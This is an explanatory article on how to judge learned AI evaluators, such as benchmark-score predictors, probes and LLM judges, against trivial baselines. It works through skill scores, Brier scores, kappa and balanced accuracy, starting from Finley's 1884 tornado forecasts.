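# Judging Learned AI Evaluators Against Trivial Baselines: Skill Scores, Win Counts and Multiple Comparisons

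## Learned evaluators, trivial predictors and measures of error

A learned evaluator is a model that estimates how well an AI system performs without running the full test. Its builders normally report the size of its errors, but that number is hard to interpret without comparing it to the error of a trivial predictor. A trivial predictor is one that takes little or no learning, such as a constant, a median or a random guess. Meteorologists faced the same problem in a nineteenth-century dispute over tornado forecasts, which produced some of the measures that researchers now apply to AI evaluators.

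John Finley, a sergeant in the U.S. Army Signal Corps, spent March, April and May of 1884 forecasting tornadoes. He classed each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually twice a day. In July he published the results, and generally more than 95% of his forecasts had come true. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled Finley's figures into one table:

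| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. In September, Gilbert pointed out in *Finley's Tornado Predictions* that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, making 51 errors to Finley's 95.

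Finley reported his results by month and forecast period, in four rows that add up exactly to the pooled table. The March row in Murphy has a misprinted total of 774 forecasts. Its parts (43 and 728) sum to 771, and the 94.3% printed beside them is correct only with that total. The pooled table doesn't show that Finley beat a constant forecast of "no tornado" in one row, the 8-hour forecasts for May, where he made 8 errors and the constant forecast would have made 14. The constant forecast beats him in the other three rows.

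Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare. His first alternative left out the correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which someone either forecast or observed a tornado, which gives 0.228. He then subtracted from both numbers the hits expected from 100 random warnings, 100 × 51 / 2,803 or about 1.8, which reduced the score to 0.216. Two months later the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, the share of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the share of quiet occasions on which he gave a false alarm, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. The constant forecast scores zero on all three measures, so Finley did have some skill at forecasting tornadoes, but percentage correct was a poor measure of it.

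### Three kinds of learned evaluator

Some learned evaluators predict a system's score on a whole benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores. When they hid known scores and had BenchPress predict them, the median error was 4.6 points. A developer comparing many versions of a model could therefore save money by running a handful of benchmarks and inferring the scores on the others. However, an inferred score estimates what the public record would contain, and that record mixes developers' own figures with outside tests run under different settings.

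Researchers can also predict scores before a benchmark exists, which could help them decide whether it is worth building. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave language models a written description of a test, with its name removed, and asked what score GPT-4 or GPT-4o would get. On 1,523 results from 2025, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 points for guessing the average score every time.

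Other evaluators predict single answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small models that read a language model's internal activations, to predict whether it would solve a problem before it had written anything. The main use is routing, which means sending each question to a cheap model if that model will probably get it right. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this routing matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Another option is to ask a language model how likely a different model is to answer a given question correctly, as a prompt in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) does.

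A trivial predictor can beat a learned one. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried predicting success from the length of the question. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored higher in nearly every setting, but when Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered mathematics problems once each, question length scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68.

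The last kind is the language model used as a judge, which grades an existing answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges where human graders would be too slow or expensive, and they use the resulting pass rates and violation rates to help decide which model to release. A judge can fail in the same way as a constant forecast. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct, which gives any system a success rate of 100%.

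Less extreme cases resemble Finley's. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The judges were 85% and 90% accurate, but answering "no violation" every time would have been 91.7% accurate. The 85% judge found 63 of the 83 violations, the 90% judge found 47, and the constant answer would have found none. Collot and colleagues recommend comparing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations that a judge catches and the share of acceptable responses that it lets through. That puts the less accurate judge ahead, 0.81 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy always ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Peirce proposed the same measure for the tornado forecasts in 1884.

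People who check judges still rely heavily on raw agreement with human labels, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). The study collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a common test of judges, the best one agreed with humans 84.9% of the time but reached only 0.511 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Chance agreement doesn't explain the whole gap, since 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 with two equally common labels. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, and kappa presumably includes them.

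### Cases and losses

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) uses "case" to mean one system on one benchmark. A system here is a model together with its settings and tools, so one model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two systems. Studies of judges often count single responses as cases instead.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Suppose that a system answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly and an evaluator predicted 70%. Three losses in common use are:

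- Absolute error, the distance between prediction and truth: |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10.
- Squared error, the square of that distance: (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01.
- The Brier score, for probabilities of single outcomes. If the evaluator gives every question a 0.70 chance of success, then 60% of the questions cost (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and 40% cost (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, for a mean of 0.25.

Squared error is harsher on large misses, since doubling the miss makes the loss four times as large. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is less intuitive. For yes-or-no forecasts it is just the share of wrong forecasts, so Finley's is 95/2,803 = 0.034 and the constant's is 0.018. For probabilities in between, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, write out what to expect. If the true chance of success is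 p and the prediction is q, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

In the example, that is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. An evaluator that predicted exactly 60% for every question would still score 0.24. To score lower, it would have to distinguish the questions this system will solve from those it won't. A predictor that always answers 0.5 is also 0.10 away from the true rate and also scores 0.25, so the evaluator does no better than a constant in this case.

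A system that answers 90% of questions correctly is a much easier case. An evaluator that gives every question a 0.80 chance is again 0.10 off, but its Brier score is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The same size of mistake gives a score of 0.25 in one case and 0.10 in the other. An evaluator and its baseline, the trivial or simple predictor it has to beat, therefore need to be scored on the same cases. Otherwise, the difference between their losses reflects both the quality of the predictors and the difficulty of the cases each one happened to get, and the two can't be separated afterwards. Park and colleagues do use the same cases, since both 14.8 and 23.0 come from the same 1,523 results. Comparing their 14.8 with the 4.6 of Zeng and Papailiopoulos would be meaningless, because the cases differ and one figure is a mean while the other is a median.

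Testing a judge and its human baseline on the same cases may not make the comparison fair if their answer keys differ. In software engineering, researchers often compare a judge with the median rating of a human panel, but compare the humans with one another. The median is a steadier target than any one person's rating, so the judge has the easier task. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead held out each human in turn and scored that person against the median of the remaining raters on the same items. GPT-4 had seemed better than people at judging how well disputed commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change) explained the change. That advantage shrank with the matched baseline. Over all items, the best judge from each of the three re-examined studies scored below the human baseline.

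### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, run by the Stanford University research group AIMS, has fixed rules for most of this. It is one of 16 contests that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) accepted for its competition track. Teams could submit code until 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. The rules below come from AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*.

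An entry is a program that receives a description of a system (name, provider, release date, reasoning effort, and the software that runs the model on its tasks) and the text of a question. Without running the system, it returns the probability that the system answers correctly. The organisers assigned benchmarks at random to a public training pool or a private test pool, so the teams develop their programs without seeing the test benchmarks. During scoring, the program gets an anonymous label instead of the benchmark's name.

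Every test case has at least 80 distinct questions, and the organisers split them in half at random. From one half the program can reveal up to 31 of the system's graded answers. Questions arrive one at a time, and a question that the program skips does not come back. The organisers use the other half only for scoring. They compute the Brier score on it six times, when the program has seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers, and combine the six into the area under the learning curve (ALC):

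ALC = 0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

where Bₙ is the Brier score after n answers. The weights come from a plot. Placing n at log₂(n + 1) puts the six points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Straight lines join the points, and the area under them, divided by the width of 5, is the ALC. Each inner point borders two of the five strips and each end point borders one, hence 0.2 and 0.1. In the organisers' illustration, a predictor whose Brier scores run 0.22, 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09 gets an ALC of 0.140. Half of the weight falls on the scores after 0, 1 and 3 answers, so a good first guess matters a lot.

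The final score is the plain average of the ALC over cases, so a case with 40 scored questions counts as much as one with several hundred. A benchmark with five systems in the sample also has five times the influence of a benchmark with one.

Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 at every budget, because the squared distance from 0.5 is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. This baseline doesn't need to be rerun when the cases change, but the entries' scores do vary with the cases. AIMS draws a new sample of test data for every trial run during development and keeps a common sample for the final evaluation. Shan and colleagues' final version scored 0.130, 0.164 and 0.181 in three trial runs on different draws of systems. When they replayed variants of their predictor on identical simulated draws, adding both of its language-model parts improved the ALC by 0.0088, about a sixth of the spread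 between those trial runs. Comparing unmatched trial runs could easily have hidden or reversed that improvement.

Even with matched cases, "better than the baseline" can mean several things, as Finley's results show. He loses to "no tornado" but beats a forecaster who places the same number of warnings (100) at random and would expect to be right about 94.7% of the time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by Australian meteorologists, puts his improvement over chance at 36%. Whether he succeeds therefore depends on the baseline. It also depends on whether the cases are combined by counting wins, averaging the rows or pooling every forecast, because he wins in one of his four rows and loses in three, by very different margins. His 2,803 forecasts are not all independent trials of his method, because one storm system can threaten several neighbouring districts on the same afternoon.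 The number of independent cases is similarly unclear when AI systems answer the same benchmark questions.

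## Skill scores: error relative to a baseline

A skill score combines an evaluator's result and its baseline's result into one number. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, gives the general formula:

skill = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

The numerator is the improvement over the baseline, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. A perfect evaluator gets 1, an evaluator that only equals the baseline gets 0, and anything worse is negative. With a loss, the perfect score is normally zero and the formula becomes

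skill = 1 − loss / baseline loss

The fraction on the right is the relative error. If an evaluator misses by 3 points on average and its baseline by 4, the relative error is 0.75 and the skill is 0.25, or 25%.

Finley's skill over always forecasting "no tornado" is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. Random warnings would produce 147.4 errors on average, so his skill over them is 1 − 95/147.4 = 0.36. Any report of a skill score should therefore state the baseline.

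### Why a high correlation is not enough

Studies of evaluators often report the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which needs no baseline. Murphy (1988) worked out how correlation relates to skill when the loss is squared error. Call the predictions f and the actual scores x, with means f̄ and x̄, standard deviations s_f and s_x (dividing by the number of cases) and correlation r. Each error is the difference between the two means plus the difference between two deviations from those means. Squaring and averaging gives

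mean squared error = (f̄ − x̄)² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x

The baseline predicts x̄ every time, so its mean squared error is s_x². Dividing by s_x², subtracting from 1 and completing the square gives

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_x)² − ((f̄ − x̄)/s_x)²

The first term rewards correlation, and the other two penalize errors that correlation doesn't measure. The second penalizes predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together, and the third penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average.

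Here is an invented evaluator that predicts one system's scores on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Actual score | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| E | 70 | 90 | +20 |

The evaluator ranks all five benchmarks correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the actual scores. But its mean squared error is 120, while always predicting 60 gives 50. Its skill is therefore 1 − 120/50 = −1.40, the sum of the three terms, 0.98 − 2.06 − 0.32. The spread term lowers the skill most, because the predictions vary 2.4 times as much as the scores. The gap is smaller for absolute error, but the evaluator is still worse than the baseline, with an average error of 8 points against 6.

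Shrinking this evaluator's predictions and shifting them down would remove both penalties and leave a skill of 0.98, but finding the right correction would require real scores. For this reason, Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, treated the squared correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill.

Predictions can correlate moderately with outcomes and still have no skill. If they have the same mean and spread as the outcomes, the skill score reduces to 2r − 1, which is positive only when r is above 0.5. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* gives approximately the same threshold for seasonal forecasts. When r is exactly 0.5, such predictions have zero skill, but halving their spread around the mean raises the skill to 0.25, so an uncertain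 evaluator should keep its predictions closer to the average.

### Related measures

Several well-known statistics are skill scores or close relatives:

| Measure | Loss | Baseline | Relation to skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample R² | Squared error | Mean of the training outcomes | Equal to skill |
| Theil's U | Root mean squared error | No change from the last value | Skill is 1 − U, or 1 − U² in squared error |
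| MASE | Absolute error | No change, scored on the training data | 1 − MASE is only roughly skill |
| Brier skill score | Brier score | Usually the base rate | Equal to skill |
| Heidke skill score, Cohen's kappa | Share of wrong answers | Random guesses with the same answer frequencies | Equal to skill |

R² is usually described as the share of variance that a fitted model explains. For an ordinary regression, it lies between 0 and 1 on the training data but can be negative, with no lower bound, on new data. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define R² on new data as a comparison between the model and the training mean. The training mean is an estimate, so its expected squared error on a new case is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the outcomes, where n is the number of training cases. With 10 training cases, this baseline's expected squared error is 10% above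 the variance.

The model's own loss also depends on n, usually much more strongly. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) stresses that expected out-of-sample R² is therefore specific to a training sample size, unlike population R². An evaluator trained on 20 benchmarks may have a different R² when retrained on 200. Confusingly, some reports also call the squared correlation R². In the five-benchmark example, the squared correlation is 0.98, but the skill is −1.40.

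Theil's U comes from economic forecasting, where the obvious trivial baseline is a forecast of no change. Henri Theil's 1966 version divides a forecast's root mean squared error by that of the no-change forecast, so a value below 1 means the forecast has the smaller error. An earlier statistic of Theil's with the same name has a different denominator and doesn't compare the forecast with any baseline.

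The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in 2005, also uses a no-change forecast as its baseline. It divides the model's error by the average absolute one-step change in the training data, so it can disagree with skill on the test data. Suppose the training series is 10, 12, 11, 13 and the next value is 16. The absolute changes in the training data average 1.67. A model that forecasts 14 misses by 2, so its MASE is 2/1.67 = 1.2, and a value above 1 suggests the model is worse than the no-change forecast. But the no-change forecast of 13 misses by 3, so the model's skill on this test point is 33%. The advantage of using training data is that the denominator doesn't depend on a handful of test outcomes.

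For probabilities, the Brier skill score usually takes as its baseline the base rate, meaning the share of cases in which the event happens. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of Finley's occasions. A forecaster who always gave that probability would have a Brier score of 0.0179, against Finley's 0.0339, so Finley's skill is −0.90. JWGFVR splits the Brier score into three parts, and with the base rate as baseline they combine as

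skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate occasions with different frequencies of the event. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for probabilities that don't match those frequencies. Uncertainty is the base rate's own Brier score. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings and 0.9% of his other forecasts, but his yes-or-no answers amount to probabilities of 100% and 0%. His resolution is 0.0025 and his reliability penalty is 0.0186. If he had given probabilities of 28% and 0.9% instead, the penalty would have disappeared and his skill would have been 0.14. He could only have known those two numbers in hindsight, but the calculation separates his ability to tell when tornadoes were more likely from the error he added by answering only yes or no.

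The Heidke skill score applies the general formula to the share of correct answers. Its baseline is a guesser who gives each answer at random, as often as the evaluator does. If the evaluator is right with frequency p_o and this guesser with frequency p_e, the score is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Cohen's kappa has the same formula, so the two scores are equal in a two-by-two table. Finley's score of 0.36 against random warnings is his Heidke score.

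Because the guesser copies the evaluator's answer frequencies, each evaluator gets its own baseline. Collot and colleagues describe two safety judges, one 85% accurate and the other 90% accurate. The 85% judge flagged 193 of 1,000 responses. Random flagging at that rate would be right 75.6% of the time, which gives the judge a kappa of 0.39. The 90% judge flagged 111, and random flagging at that rate would be right 82.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.43. The 90% judge therefore scores higher on kappa, although the 85% judge scores higher on balanced accuracy. Both have negative skill against the shared baseline of always answering "no violation", −0.81 for the 85% judge and −0.20 for the 90% judge.

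### Targets other than perfection

Perfection is often out of reach. Predicting the direction of a stock price correctly 55% of the time is impressive, but 55% would be terrible for the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this comparison to motivate a measure for economics:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

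The best achievable error here is the lowest that anyone could reach with the same information about each case. It is estimated by the error of a lookup table that predicts the average training outcome for each distinct combination of inputs. The table needs many observations per combination, which laboratory experiments can supply. By this measure, cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete even though its mean squared error was 67.38. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

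Completeness and skill can differ widely. For the system in the earlier example, which answers 60% of questions correctly, always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the best achievable score without seeing the questions is 0.24. An evaluator that always predicts 0.645 has an expected score of 0.242. That improvement of 0.008 is about 3% of the baseline's score, which is the evaluator's skill, and about 80% of the achievable improvement, which is its completeness. If its builders then let it read the questions, the best achievable score presumably improves, so an evaluator that ignores the text and keeps predicting 0.645 becomes less complete.

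Recent AI studies replace the best achievable result with a strong known one. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) define "simple baseline strength" as 0 for a trivial predictor and 1 for a published deep learning result. They had Claude Opus 5 build a baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks from journals in the Nature, Science and Cell families. The median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%, and on 12 tasks the automatic baseline matched or beat the published model. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no scorable result. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

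Some of these baselines were not very simple, since 47 of the 157 scored programs used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Claude could also read the published score for most tasks while it worked. Even so, with only a skill score over the trivial predictor, many of the published models would have looked good, and readers would not have learned that a program written in one attempt could do nearly as well.

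Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, use a similar scale for agents that enter machine-learning contests. A do-nothing submission gets 0 and the threshold for a gold medal is 100. Percentage changes on such a scale need care because they depend on what the gain is divided by. Better memory management raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 70.5 to 76.1 and gpt-6-sol's from 93.2 to 94.7, which they report as gains of 7.9% and 1.6%. Measured against the remaining distance to gold, the gains are about 19% and 22%.

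### EvalCast: predicting scores from descriptions

Park and colleagues had language models forecast the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the errors they report can be converted directly into skill scores. Their dataset, EvalCast, has 2,290 records, 767 from 2023–2024 and 1,523 from 2025. Each record pairs a published score, rescaled to 0–100, with a description of the test. A language model wrote each description from the paper that reported the score and the paper that introduced the test's dataset, leaving out the dataset's name and any results. The researchers checked 60 descriptions against the papers and found no leaked scores, but one description revealed the dataset's identity.

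They had no separate training set, so they used the average of all the test scores as their trivial predictor. They also trained two conventional regressions on numerical representations of the descriptions, predicting each tenth of the records from a fit to the other nine-tenths. Nearest neighbours averages the scores of the most similar descriptions, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in points, the skill over the test-set mean calculated from the MAE, and the correlation r.

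| Predictor | MAE, 2023–24 | Skill | r | MAE, 2025 | Skill | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set mean | 21.4 | 0% | – | 23.0 | 0% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.9 | 7% | 0.30 | 21.2 | 8% | 0.22 |
| XGBoost | 20.3 | 5% | 0.30 | 21.4 | 7% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 31% | 0.69 | 14.8 | 36% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 15.0 | 30% | 0.68 | 15.5 | 33% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 8% | 0.40 | 19.6 | 15% | 0.41 |
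| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 22.9 | −7% | 0.37 | 22.5 | 2% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.5 | −10% | 0.40 | 21.4 | 7% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | −5% | 0.44 | 19.5 | 15% | 0.43 |

GPT-5's error is almost identical in the two periods, but its skill rises from 31% to 36% because predicting the mean gives a larger error in 2025, when the scores are more spread out. Arguably, GPT-5 did better in 2025, since it kept its error steady on a harder set, but you couldn't tell that from its error alone.

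On the 2023–2024 records, Qwen2.5-72B has a higher correlation than the nearest-neighbour regression (0.44 against 0.30), but its skill is negative, while the regression's is 7%. Murphy's decomposition doesn't apply exactly to absolute error, but the pattern is the same as in the five-benchmark example. The model can tell harder tests from easier ones to some extent, but it still does worse than someone who ignores the descriptions and always predicts the average. The correlation of 0.62 in the table, which Park and colleagues give for GPT-5 on all the 2025 records, looks doubtful because when they divide those records by peer review, or by whether the dataset is new, every part has a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69.

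The baseline has a slight advantage because it uses the average of the scores it has to predict, which no real forecaster could know in advance, but this hardly matters with hundreds of records. It is also handicapped by using the mean, since the median minimises absolute error. Skill over the median would therefore be somewhat lower than the figures above. The regression's 7% isn't among the results that passed the researchers' significance test, which treats the records as independent even though many share a source paper.

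Memorised results could also explain some of GPT-5's skill. Park and colleagues tested this with 79 new records from 52 papers, making forecasts before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points against 25.5 for the mean, a skill of 41%, and with web search its skill was 45%. The sample is small, but memorisation can't easily explain a result that strong. In a pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts with an error of 19.6 points, against 21.7 for the mean. Their skill of 10% was well below GPT-5's on the main sets, although their sample was different and much smaller.

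A typical error of 15 points is still too large for most uses of a benchmark score. Ranking seems more promising, and it may be all a researcher needs when choosing which of several planned tests to build. When Park and colleagues compared subsets of the same test under matched conditions, GPT-5 put pairs in the right order nearly 20 percentage points more often than Qwen3-32B, though its error was only 4 to 5 points lower.

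### Objections to skill scores

Skill has an upper limit of 1 and no lower limit. An evaluator that halves the baseline's loss on one task and doubles it on another scores +0.5 and −1, for an average of −0.25. Average skill over many tasks can therefore depend heavily on a few tasks where the evaluator does badly.

The worst cases arise when the baseline is nearly perfect. Suppose every system scores about 98% on an easy benchmark, so a constant prediction misses by 0.5 points and the evaluator by 1.0. The evaluator's skill is then −100%, even though the half-point difference is negligible. On a benchmark where the constant misses by 20 points, the same difference gives a skill of −2.5%. If the baseline makes no errors, skill is undefined. The Brier skill score has the same problem with rare events, because a small sample may contain hardly any of them.

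Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that forecasters should mostly stop using skill scores for probabilities. Weather agencies, including the UK Met Office, use them as headline figures. One of his complaints is that the formula measures progress towards a perfect score that no forecaster can reach. Even a flawless model of the atmosphere would start from imperfect observations, so a skill of 0.4 might already be the best possible. He would prefer to put the best achievable score in the denominator, which is the same idea as completeness, but says it is never available. Fudenberg and colleagues' table lookup partly solves this problem where the same inputs recur many times. Evaluators of AI systems may be in a better position than weather forecasters, because researchers can run a system on the same question repeatedly and measure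 how much its answers vary.

He also shows that skill is biased in small samples. Take two forecasters whose errors are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so that neither is better. Over N forecasts, the ratio of their mean squared errors has an expected value of N/(N − 2), and the expected skill is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

That is −25% for 10 forecasts and −2% for 100. This happens because the skill score divides by the baseline's loss. When a lucky sample makes that loss small, the skill can become very negative, and equally unlucky samples don't offset it.

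This objection is weaker when the evaluator and the baseline face the same cases. A hard case tends to raise both losses, and Hawinkel and colleagues note that the squared errors of the model and the baseline usually have a considerable positive covariance, which reduces the bias. Wheatcroft also warns that the bias makes tests too likely to declare the baseline better, but this depends on the test. Skill is negative exactly when the evaluator's loss is larger than the baseline's, so a bootstrap that resamples the cases and counts how often skill falls below zero gives the same answer as one that uses the difference in losses. In Wheatcroft's example, each forecaster comes out ahead half the time.

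A more serious problem is that skill scores for probabilities can be improper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is proper, but dividing it by a baseline's loss can make it improper, because that loss depends on the outcome. Suppose the baseline always predicts 10%, and an evaluator estimates that a system has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. The baseline's loss is 0.01 if the system fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. Dividing by these losses gives the evaluator's squared error 81 times as much weight when the system fails as when it succeeds. The evaluator would therefore maximise its expected skill on this one question by reporting 0.3% instead of 20%.

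Adding up each of the two losses over many questions before dividing mostly solves this problem. If the evaluator gives the same probability for 10 independent questions like this one, its best answer is about 6%. With 100 questions it is about 19%, close to the honest answer of 20%. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) likewise limits the guarantee to large test samples. Averaging the skill scores of single questions doesn't remove the problem, however many questions there are.

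Two other remedies work at any sample size. One is a constant baseline of 0.5, as in the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition. Its loss is the same whatever the outcome, so skill relative to it is a rescaled Brier score and remains proper. The other is Robert Winkler's 1994 skill score, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) discusses as an alternative to the usual one. Its denominator depends on whether the forecast is above or below the baseline, not on the outcome, and in the example the evaluator's best answer is again 20%.

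Wheatcroft's alternative is the difference between the two losses, which he calls relative skill. It is unbiased, and for some scores it has meaningful units. The ignorance score, for example, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the difference is the average number of bits of information that one forecaster provides beyond the other. He accepts that a 25% cut in mean absolute error is easy to understand, but doubts that a 25% cut in the Brier score is very informative.

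Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, take nearly the opposite view. They find raw average scores hard to interpret and regard skill scores as the natural way to judge whether an improvement is large enough to matter. They suggest that a 10% gain over a simple method might justify adopting a new one, while a 1% gain might not. To account for sampling error, they put confidence bands around skill. In one of their economic examples, a forecasting model has positive skill at every horizon, starting at 15%, but the bands support a real improvement only up to the third quarter.

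For benchmark scores, the plain difference can't exceed the baseline's error, a weakness that Wheatcroft doesn't address. If the mean is off by only 5 points, no evaluator can improve on it by 8. GPT-5's advantage in EvalCast is 6.7 points in the first period and 8.2 in the second, so the difference, like the skill, grows with the spread of the scores. The ratio at least adjusts for scale, but the difference is safer when the baseline's loss is close to zero.

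Researchers can avoid the choice by publishing both losses for every group of cases they discuss, so that readers can calculate either measure. Park and colleagues give the mean's error for each period as a whole, but not for the seven kinds of benchmark they sort the 2025 records into. GPT-5's smallest error among these is 12.0 points, on the 60 records from multilingual tests. Without the baseline's error on those records, readers can't tell whether GPT-5 forecasts them unusually well or whether their scores vary less.

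## Which trivial predictor to compare with

An evaluator's builders can raise its skill score without improving the evaluator by comparing it with a weaker baseline. Naming the baseline helps readers only if they know how hard it is to beat. The loss partly determines which baseline to use, because the best constant prediction depends on the loss.

### The best constant for each loss

Suppose five systems score 20, 80, 85, 90 and 95 on a benchmark. Their mean is 74 and their median is 85. If the same number has to be predicted for all five, the median gives the lowest total absolute error. Raising the prediction slightly brings it closer to every score above it and takes it further from every score below it, so the total error falls as long as more scores lie above the prediction than below it, which is true until it reaches the median.

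For squared error the best number is the mean, because the mean squared error of a constant c is

variance + (c − mean)²

and the second part vanishes only at the mean. In the example:

| Constant | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 74 | 21.6 | 754 |
| Median, 85 | 17.0 | 875 |

An evaluator that misses these scores by 19 points on average has a skill of 12% compared with always predicting the mean, and −12% compared with always predicting the median. The two differ this much because one system scored far below the others. If the scores were distributed symmetrically, the mean and the median would be equal.

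The Brier score is squared error on outcomes of 0 or 1, so the constant prediction with the lowest score is the mean outcome, or base rate. When a system answers 90% of questions correctly, always predicting 0.9 scores 0.09 and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. An evaluator that scores 0.10 on this system has 60% skill relative to the constant 0.5 but −11% relative to the base rate.

Absolute error is a poor loss for probabilities because the best constant prediction is the median outcome, which is 0 or 1, whichever is more common. If a system succeeds 60% of the time, always predicting 1 gives an average error of 0.40, while predicting the true rate of 0.6 gives 0.48. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that under this loss forecasters gain by reporting 0 or 1 instead of the probability they believe. For a judge that can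 only answer yes or no, the natural loss is the share of wrong answers, and the best constant is again the more common label.

### Random predictors

Random guesses are much easier to beat than a good constant. Suppose a predictor draws each prediction at random from the distribution of the outcomes. Prediction and outcome are then independent and have the same mean and variance, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances. That is twice the error from always predicting the mean (1,508 against 754 in the example). Predicting the mean therefore has 50% skill over random draws, even though it gives every system the same prediction.

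For yes-or-no outcomes, three predictors that know nothing get three different Brier scores:

| Predictor | Expected Brier score | Skill of the constant 0.5 over it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss answers (0 or 1) | 0.50 | 50% |
| Random probabilities, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |

These scores hold at any base rate. All three predictors average 0.5 and differ only in how much their predictions vary. A random predictor's expected Brier score is the score from always predicting its average, plus the variance of its predictions. That variance is 1/12 for uniform probabilities and 1/4 for coin tosses.

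*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark on which AI agents forecast questions from prediction markets, gives the random predictor's score as about one third. An agent that scored 0.30 would have 10% skill over that predictor but −20% over a predictor that always answers 50%. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not do significantly better than always answering 50% on questions from a live forecasting tournament.

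Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score that averages a loss over single forecasts can't give every unskilled forecaster the same score, so there is no shared score to count as zero skill. Under a strictly proper score, always forecasting the base rate scores better than always forecasting any other probability, so constant forecasts can't all tie.

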